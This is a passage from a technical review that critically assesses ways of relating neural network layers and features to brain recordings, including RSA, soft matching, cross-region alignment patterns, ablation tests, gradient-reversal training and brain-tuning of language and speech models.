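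| Network | Average best correlation | RSA agreement with regression weights | Similarity to FactorTopy map | Similarity to single-layer regression map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP transformer | 0.233 | 0.188 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet classifier | 0.207 | 0.216 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| MAE | 0.225 | 0.501 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| DINOv2 | 0.216 | 0.194 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| SAM | 0.198 | 0.371 | 0.22 | 0.73 |

Mao and colleagues treat the regression weights as the ground truth and describe the agreement as high. That is fair for MAE but not for CLIP, which has the lowest agreement of the five networks and is the one they interpret in most detail. For one participant, CLIP's value is only 0.048. It is unclear which method causes the low agreement. The regression weights are a poor standard because correlated channels leave them poorly determined. Comparing the predicted responses instead would avoid this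 problem.

The similarity scores for the layer maps are also hard to interpret, because the researchers do not say whether they subtract the average layer number before computing cosine similarity. If they used raw layer numbers from 0 to 11, two unrelated maps with voxels spread evenly over the layers would have a similarity of about 0.72. The differences between the columns are still informative. SAE-BrainMap's agreement with single-layer regression is about the same for most networks, but its agreement with FactorTopy drops sharply for MAE and SAM. Both groups used a 12-layer MAE, yet FactorTopy assigned no voxels to its last layer, while SAE-BrainMap matched that layer to high-level areas. This may be partly because FactorTopy also uses the patch tokens of each image.

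Mao and colleagues report hierarchy slopes of 0.87 to 0.94, but these measure something different from FactorTopy's much lower slopes. The formula they give is a cosine similarity, apparently between each voxel's layer number and a value of 0 for early areas or 1 for high-level ones. If half the voxels were in high-level areas, a map with no hierarchy, which put every voxel in the same layer, would still score √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

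### Two accounts of CLIP

FactorTopy matched CLIP's last two layers to the body and face areas. In SAE-BrainMap, the high-level areas matched layers 10 and 11 better than layer 12, which Mao and colleagues think is probably specialised for the network's training task. But Yang and colleagues used a 12-layer CLIP trained on at most 140 million images, while Mao and colleagues used OpenAI's original, trained on 400 million. CLIP's map changed a great deal with the amount of training data, so the one-layer difference between the two results may have nothing to do with the method.

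Mao and colleagues also propose a more detailed account of CLIP, in which the early layers process low-level information, this information fades in the middle layers as the network forms representations of scenes and bodies, and the last layers reconstruct it. FactorTopy's map does not show this return to low-level information, but it could not, because it gives each voxel only one colour.

The evidence for this story is the average activation of each voxel's matched feature in each layer, which doesn't measure information. A feature that has a value of 5 for every photograph has a high average but carries no information about any of them. The averages also depend on the scale of the activations, because the researchers do not standardise the values at this stage. If the last layers produced larger numbers overall, features matched to V1 would seem to become more active again. The same objection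 applies to their finding that activations vary more in later layers, which they take as a sign of more complex content. A better test would be whether V1's responses to new photographs are easier to predict from the last layers than from the middle ones.

### Comparing similarities between images

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) fits no weights. The researcher measures how differently the network responds to the two images in every possible pair, then does the same for the brain region. The score is the correlation between the two lists of differences. A hundred images give 4,950 pairs, regardless of how many units the network has or how many voxels the brain region has.

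Because RSA only uses differences between images, it cannot identify which units carry the information. In the earlier example of a network with one unit for faces and one for outdoor scenes, a portrait gives activations of (1, 0), a landscape (0, 1), and a person outdoors (1, 1). The straight-line distance is 1.41 between the portrait and the landscape, and 1 between each of them and the picture of a person outdoors. If a second network rotates these activations by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, −0.71), (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, 0). All three distances are unchanged, but neither unit now responds only to faces.

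RSA also does not reweight the network's units when it computes distances, so a feature that the network relies on may vary too little to affect the score, as in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments with easy and hard features. Confounds are at least as much of a problem as in regression. If all the animals in a set of pictures have fur and all the vehicles are shiny, a network that responds to texture and a brain region that responds to shape will group the pictures in the same way.

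### Matching units one to one

*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) takes the opposite approach and uses a score that depends on individual units. For two networks of the same size, it pairs each unit in one with a single unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest average correlation. Reordering the units leaves the score unchanged, but mixing them can change it. In the example above, if faces and outdoor scenes occur independently and equally often, the face unit's correlation with either mixed unit is at most 0.71, although the two mixed units together contain all the information about faces.

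They extend the idea to networks of different sizes by letting units share partners in fixed proportions. With rᵢⱼ for the correlation between unit i of one network and unit j of the other, the score is the largest possible value of

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼrᵢⱼ

where P contains the shares. Each unit of a network with Nₓ units must give away a total share of 1/Nₓ, and each unit of a network with Nᵧ units must receive 1/Nᵧ. Every unit in both networks therefore has to be used.

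SAE-BrainMap has no such restriction. Many voxels can share a feature, and most features may have no matching voxel. Khosla and Williams call this semi-matching and show why it can mislead. Let X and Y be networks of three units each, with no correlation between them, and let Z contain all six units. Every unit in X and Y has a perfect match in Z, so semi-matching gives both networks a score of 1 when compared with Z. Soft matching gives each a score of ½, because each has no counterpart for half of Z's units. Under semi-matching, a large enough network will look similar to almost anything, which is a concern for SAE-BrainMap because it uses 12,288 features per layer.

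Khosla and Williams tested soft matching on brain data from four participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset, using four networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They compared the networks with three divisions of the high-level visual cortex. The ventral stream is associated with recognising objects, and the dorsal and lateral streams are associated with functions such as guiding actions and perceiving social situations. Linear regression gave similar results for all four networks and all three streams. With soft matching, the networks fitted the ventral stream best, and convolutional networks fitted it better than transformers did.

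They point out that these results agree with what neuroscientists would expect. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the measure captures the right thing. A different method at least supports a similar conclusion about the brain itself. *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* breaks each stream's responses into sparse components and finds clear differences between the streams, with components for faces, places, bodies, text and food in the ventral stream.

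Voxels are poorly suited to one-to-one matching. A voxel averages the activity of many neurons, and its borders are set by the scanner's grid. Moving that grid by half a voxel would change each voxel's response without changing the brain, so there is little reason to expect a network to have a unit for each voxel. One-to-one matching makes more sense between two artificial networks. Khosla and Williams found that units in such networks matched better in their original form than after a random rotation, even when the networks had different designs or training data. This suggests that individual units are not arbitrary, and that RSA leaves out real information.

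### Patterns across brain regions

Under all these methods, several networks can still match a region equally well. Höfling et al. therefore compare how a network layer relates to many regions at once. They use fMRI recordings of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second video clips, and divide the visual cortex into 19 regions. Their 47 models include image classifiers, CLIP, video networks and a network trained to recover the three-dimensional structure of a scene.

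They first compared the models in the usual way, choosing the best layer for each model and region on the training clips and scoring it on 102 test clips. They then repeatedly resampled the ten participants to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the best model's average score, and counted any model whose average fell within it as equivalent to the best. Most regions had several equivalent models, with quite different designs and training. With linear regression, the best models predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every region. The benchmark could therefore no longer distinguish these models well, and the researchers relied mainly on RSA for the rest of the study.

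For the new test, the researchers compared one person's responses in a region such as V1 with another person's responses in all 19 regions. These 19 scores form the region's alignment pattern. A model layer's pattern consists of its scores for the same regions. The researchers then correlated the model's pattern with the brain's.

A shorter list shows how this can separate two models with the same score. The numbers here are invented:

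| Source of the pattern | V1 | V2 | V4 | Face area | Correlation with brain pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| another person's V1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – |
| model A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.996 |
| model B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.41 |

Both models score 0.8 for V1, but model B scores almost as high for the face area, so what it shares with V1 is not specific to V1.

The brain patterns were consistent across people and differed between regions. They also resembled the pattern of physical connections between regions, estimated from scans of 1,065 other people, but the resemblance was significantly above chance in only six of the 19 regions. No model reproduced the brain patterns as well as another person's brain did. The V-JEPA 2 video models had the highest scores overall but low pattern similarity in most regions. Requiring a model to be among the best on both measures ruled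 out most candidates.

Höfling et al. conclude that a good score may be enough for a tool that predicts brain responses, but not for a model of how the brain works. Labeling a network layer requires something closer to the stricter standard. If a layer matches FFA only slightly better than it matches V1 and the scene areas, calling it a face layer is unjustified.

A matching pattern would not show that the label is correct either. The correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so in the example above, a model scoring 0.09, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.01 would have a perfect pattern even though it matched hardly anything. The researchers therefore also require a high score. The test also assumes that a region's counterpart is a single layer, so a network that spreads the same information over three layers could fail it. Confounds can affect the pattern just as they affect a single score. If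 movement in the clips drives some regions more than others in everyone's brain, a feature that registers only movement could reproduce the pattern of a region that responds strongly to movement.

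## Tests that change the network

Encoding models, sparse features and RSA all compare a network's activations with brain responses while leaving the network unchanged. They can show that a layer contains information about faces, but the network may not use that information. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change the mapped feature and see whether the network's outputs change.

### Units that match but have no effect

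Suppose units A and B in the same layer both output 1 for photographs with a face and 0 for all others. The next layer gives A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 0. Both units predict an FFA voxel equally well, so a map could label either one "face". If a researcher ablates A by fixing its output at 0, the network stops detecting faces, but ablating B changes nothing.

In real networks, too, a unit's preference can be a poor guide to its importance. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes experiments that silenced units in image classifiers. A unit's selectivity for one class of image was only weakly related to the drop in overall accuracy when it was silenced. Selectivity correlated slightly more strongly with the largest drop for any single class, with an absolute correlation of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were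 unimportant.

An ablation that has no effect can also mislead. If the network detects a face whenever unit a or unit b is active, removing one of them does no harm. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), removing two units together from a small network did more damage than the combined damage from removing each one separately. A researcher who finds no effect should therefore try removing larger groups before concluding that the network doesn't use the units.

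### Testing a face label

To test a map directly, a researcher would fix each unit that the map labels "face" at its average value across many photographs. This removes the information in the units but keeps their usual level of activation. The researcher would then measure how well the network detects faces, tells people apart, and recognises other things such as bodies, scenes and objects. For comparison, the researcher would do the same to an equal number of other units in the same layer, chosen at random from those whose activations vary about as much.

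Suppose a network scores 90% on faces and 85% on scenes. Removing 50 mapped units lowers these scores to 55% and 83%, so the drop is 33 points larger for faces than for scenes. Removing 50 control units lowers both scores by 2 points, to 88% and 83%. Repeating the control with many random sets of 50 units would show how often a 33-point gap arises by chance.

| Removing the mapped units | Removing the control units | What follows for the label "face" |
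|---|---|---|
| harms face tasks much more than others | has little effect | support |
| harms all tasks about equally | has little effect | the units matter, but the label is too narrow |
| harms face tasks | harms face tasks just as much | no support, since the map did no better than chance |
| harms another task, such as recognising bodies, but not face tasks | has little effect | evidence against it |
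| has no effect | has no effect | the network ignores the units or has substitutes for them |

FactorTopy labels layers and combinations of channels rather than single units, so the test needs a small change. If the transformation Bₗ is a plain matrix, layer l affects the prediction for voxel i only through the direction Bₗᵀwᵢ. Let u be that direction, scaled to length 1. The researcher can remove it from each token x with

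x′ = x − (u · x)u

For u = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), u · x is 3, so x′ is (3.2, −2.4) and u · x′ is 0. Rescaling the layers changes FactorTopy's layer weights but not u, because u has a fixed length. The researcher could therefore test each layer in turn without relying on the layer weights. As a control, the researcher would remove random directions along which the activations vary as much as they do along u. FactorTopy's fine-tuning experiments do not replace this test, because they changed every layer at once.

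### The closest published experiments

No published study appears to have removed the units that a fitted brain map labels and then measured the effect on the corresponding task. The closest experiment is by AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a network that processes images, sound and text. They gave its units positions on a flat sheet and trained it further so that neighbouring units would respond alike. They then looked for face units by showing the network the kind of videos researchers use to locate the fusiform face area (FFA) in people.

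When researchers suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units in the part of the network that processes images, the network's ability to identify faces fell almost to zero, but its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects remained largely intact. Suppressing the units for those other categories reduced face identification only slightly. When the researchers instead pushed 15% of the face-selective units towards their "face" response, the network classified nearly every stimulus as a face.

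These results would support a face label, but AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the units by their responses to videos, not from brain data. Units chosen in a similar way did predict responses in FFA, with a correlation of about 0.74 after correcting for noise, but a fitted map might not have picked the same units. A researcher could test this by fitting such a map to this network, removing an equal number of the units it assigns to FFA, and comparing the losses. If videos alone can locate the face units, a brain map is useful mainly for finding functions that nobody thought to test with videos.

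A researcher can also change the network and measure how the brain score changes. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes language models that surprisingly predicted activity in the auditory cortex, although they were trained only on text. Longer written words tend to have more speech sounds, so a model that registers word length can predict responses to sound. When Toneva's group disrupted the model's information about word length, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. This shows where the brain score came from, but not whether the model uses word length to process text.

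### Altering BERT's attention

The idea of using brain recordings to interpret a language model and then changing the model goes back at least to *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing (in the brain)* (Toneva and Wehbe, 2019). Toneva and Wehbe used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*, one word every half second. Like Yang and colleagues, they described each layer by what was already known about the brain regions it predicted. For instance, some language regions respond to isolated words as well as longer passages, while others respond only to passages. They warned against "reverse inference", which is concluding that a process is taking place because a region associated with it is active. The same mistake is possible with map labels, because a region can take part in several processes.

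One of Toneva and Wehbe's four models was BERT, a 12-layer transformer that fills in missing words. In each layer, learned attention weights determine how much each word's representation draws on the other words. The researchers replaced these with equal weights, one layer at a time. They expected this to worsen the brain predictions, and in most of the deeper layers it did. In layers 1 to 6, however, the predictions improved for contexts of up to 25 words.

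They then tested whether the altered networks were also better at grammar. The networks had to choose the right word in 13 types of sentence, such as "is" or "are" in "the game that the guard hates is bad". The paper reports significant improvements in eight of the 13, but no single network improved on all eight. The averages below are calculated from the paper's figures and give each type of sentence equal weight.

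| Layer with equal attention | Sentence types with significant improvement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 88.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 88.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 88.2% |
| 6 | 4 | 88.8% |
| 11 | 0 | 86.2% |

On average, the networks altered in early layers were about as accurate as the original, with gains on some sentences and losses on others. Altering layer 2 raised accuracy from 85% to 93% on sentences where a prepositional phrase separated the subject from its verb, but lowered it from 79% to 72% on one type of relative clause. The abstract's claim that the more brain-aligned model "outperforms the original model" is therefore too strong.

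More encouragingly, equal attention in layer 11 did the most harm to brain prediction and also made grammar worse. Brain recordings may therefore help researchers guess which changes a network will tolerate. But the experiment does not test a label for any region, because it removed a layer's whole pattern of attention rather than a feature matched to one brain area.

### Training a network to predict the brain badly

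Merlin and Toneva tried to remove the information in a language model that predicts brain responses while leaving the rest of the model intact. They used BERT, the small version of GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The brain data were fMRI recordings of eight people reading one chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading 11 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*.

During training, each network had two output stages. One predicted words, as in ordinary language modelling. The other predicted responses in the brain's language regions. Training improved the brain predictor as usual, but a "gradient reversal layer" flipped the sign of the correction that it passed back to the network. The predictor kept looking for information about the brain responses, and the network kept changing in ways that made this information harder to find. Merlin and Toneva combined the two aims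 in the loss

L = 0.1 × L_language + 10 × L_brain

where L_brain is the negative of the squared correlation between predicted and actual responses, averaged over voxels. Squaring matters because a correlation of −1 contains as much information as one of 1. With the squared correlation, the network does best when the predictions are unrelated to the responses.

The comparison models, called "brain preserving", went through the same procedure with the same text and reversed training signal, but the fMRI images were shuffled so that they no longer matched the words. Merlin and Toneva counted a comparison as valid only if the misaligned model predicted brain activity significantly worse and the two models did not differ significantly in predicting words. For BERT and the *Harry Potter* data, the models for six of the eight participants met both conditions.

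They then tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering syntax, semantics, discourse, reasoning and morphology (the forms of words). For each dataset, they trained a small classifier to extract the answer from the model's activations, using six random starting points. A model scored a win if it did significantly better than its counterpart.

The brain-preserving models won significantly more often overall. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama with both sets of recordings. For GPT-2, it was just short of significant with the *Harry Potter* recordings (p = 0.055) and inconsistent with the *Moth* recordings, where training had removed less of the brain-related information.

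Merlin and Toneva describe the losses as especially pronounced in semantics and syntax, but neither difference was statistically significant when averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset. In the separate combinations, the difference was significant in four for syntax and in three for semantics. The size of the losses is hard to judge because the paper charts them as win rates and does not give average falls in accuracy. A reliable drop from 80% to 79% counts as one win, the same as a drop from 80% to 50%.

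### Other explanations for the losses

Merlin and Toneva conclude that "brain alignment is necessary to maintain linguistic competence". The training may instead have damaged useful features that have no special connection with the brain. Shuffling the images controls for the extra training and for the text, but perhaps not for the amount of damage. Shuffled images are nearly impossible to predict, so the brain-preserving network has little information to remove. The misaligned network has to remove whatever predicts the real images, which may require much larger changes.

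Equal performance at predicting words does not rule this out, because Merlin and Toneva measured it on held-out parts of the same texts, where a damaged feature might rarely matter. Failing to find a significant difference between two models is also weaker evidence than showing that they are equally good.

Another problem is that the benchmark tests for some of the simple features that account for much of a language model's brain score. Its syntax tasks include one on sentence length, and its semantics tasks include one on which words a sentence contains. If the training removes information about length or individual words because that information helps to predict fMRI responses, the model will do worse on these tasks whether or not understanding language depends on resemblance to the brain.

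A stricter control would keep the reversed training but replace the brain responses with something equally predictable, such as random mixtures of the model's own features. If removing these did as much harm, we could learn little about the brain from the losses. The conclusion would be much stronger if removing the brain-related information did more harm, especially after controlling for length and individual words.

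Merlin and Toneva also trained "brain-tuned" models to predict the brain responses better. These outperformed the brain-preserving models in all six combinations. Damage to the misaligned models cannot explain that result, but the brain-preserving models had also gone through reversed training, which could have harmed them too. The original, untouched models are a fairer comparison, and the brain-tuned models did significantly better than them overall in four of the six combinations.

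The results support the more modest conclusion that some of the information that predicts brain responses is also useful for language tasks. They do not test what a match with any particular region means, because the training used the language regions together. The same method could test this in a vision network. A researcher could remove the information that predicts FFA from one copy of CLIP and the information that predicts the scene area PPA from another, then compare how much worse each copy does on faces and scenes.

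### Brain-tuning

Brain-tuning means fine-tuning a network to predict brain recordings. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) applied it to the speech models Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and Whisper's encoder. The recordings came from eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. A linear stage predicted voxel activity from the model's averaged output, and training adjusted this stage and the model's transformer layers. The researchers set aside one story for the final test.

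Brain-tuning raised the scores of Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT in the higher language regions by about 30%, but Whisper's scores did not improve significantly. None of the models improved significantly in the primary auditory cortex. Training on brain recordings that no longer matched the audio lowered the scores, so the gains depended on the correct brain responses.

Moussa and colleagues also measured how much of each score depended on simple properties of speech, such as its sounds and frequencies. They used regression to remove one of these properties from the activations, then refitted the encoding model. If the score falls from 0.30 to 0.12, for example, the property accounts for (0.30 − 0.12)/0.30 = 60% of it. After brain-tuning, the scores in the higher language regions depended less on these properties in all three models, including Whisper.

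The original and brain-tuned models predicted activity in the same language regions, but the original relied more on the sounds of speech. Labelling both models "semantic" because they predicted this activity would hide that difference.

Brain-tuned models also did better on most of the other tasks, such as recognising words and speech sounds, though not consistently on recognising emotions. The recordings therefore seem to contain information that the models can use, but brain data may not be the only source of it. Fine-tuning the speech models on activations from the text models GPT-2 and Llama 2 improved performance on the two tasks that brain-tuning helped most.

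Later studies suggest that the changes are not specific to one person's recordings. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, trained models on recordings from several participants together and report brain scores up to 50% higher, with gains on new datasets. The tuned models also needed only a fifth as much data to predict a new person's responses. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that the benefits extend to recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, so it is less likely that the models merely learned quirks of fMRI.

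None of this explains how the original network works, because brain-tuning produces a different one. A high brain score is also weaker evidence of a natural resemblance when the network was trained to get one. Toneva mainly wants to make better models for studying the brain, and for that purpose the change is an advantage.

Brain-tuning could still test a region's label if the researcher predicted which tasks would improve and then tuned a network towards that region alone. *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition* (2025) comes close to this. It tuned models towards the superior temporal sulcus, a region associated with social perception, using brain recordings from people watching the sitcom *Friends*. The models became better at detecting sarcasm, even in a test without clips from *Friends*, but not at predicting sentiment and emotion. A broad label such as "social cognition"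 would have suggested gains on both tasks. Tuning the same models towards a region with a different function would show whether the improvement in detecting sarcasm depended on the choice of region.
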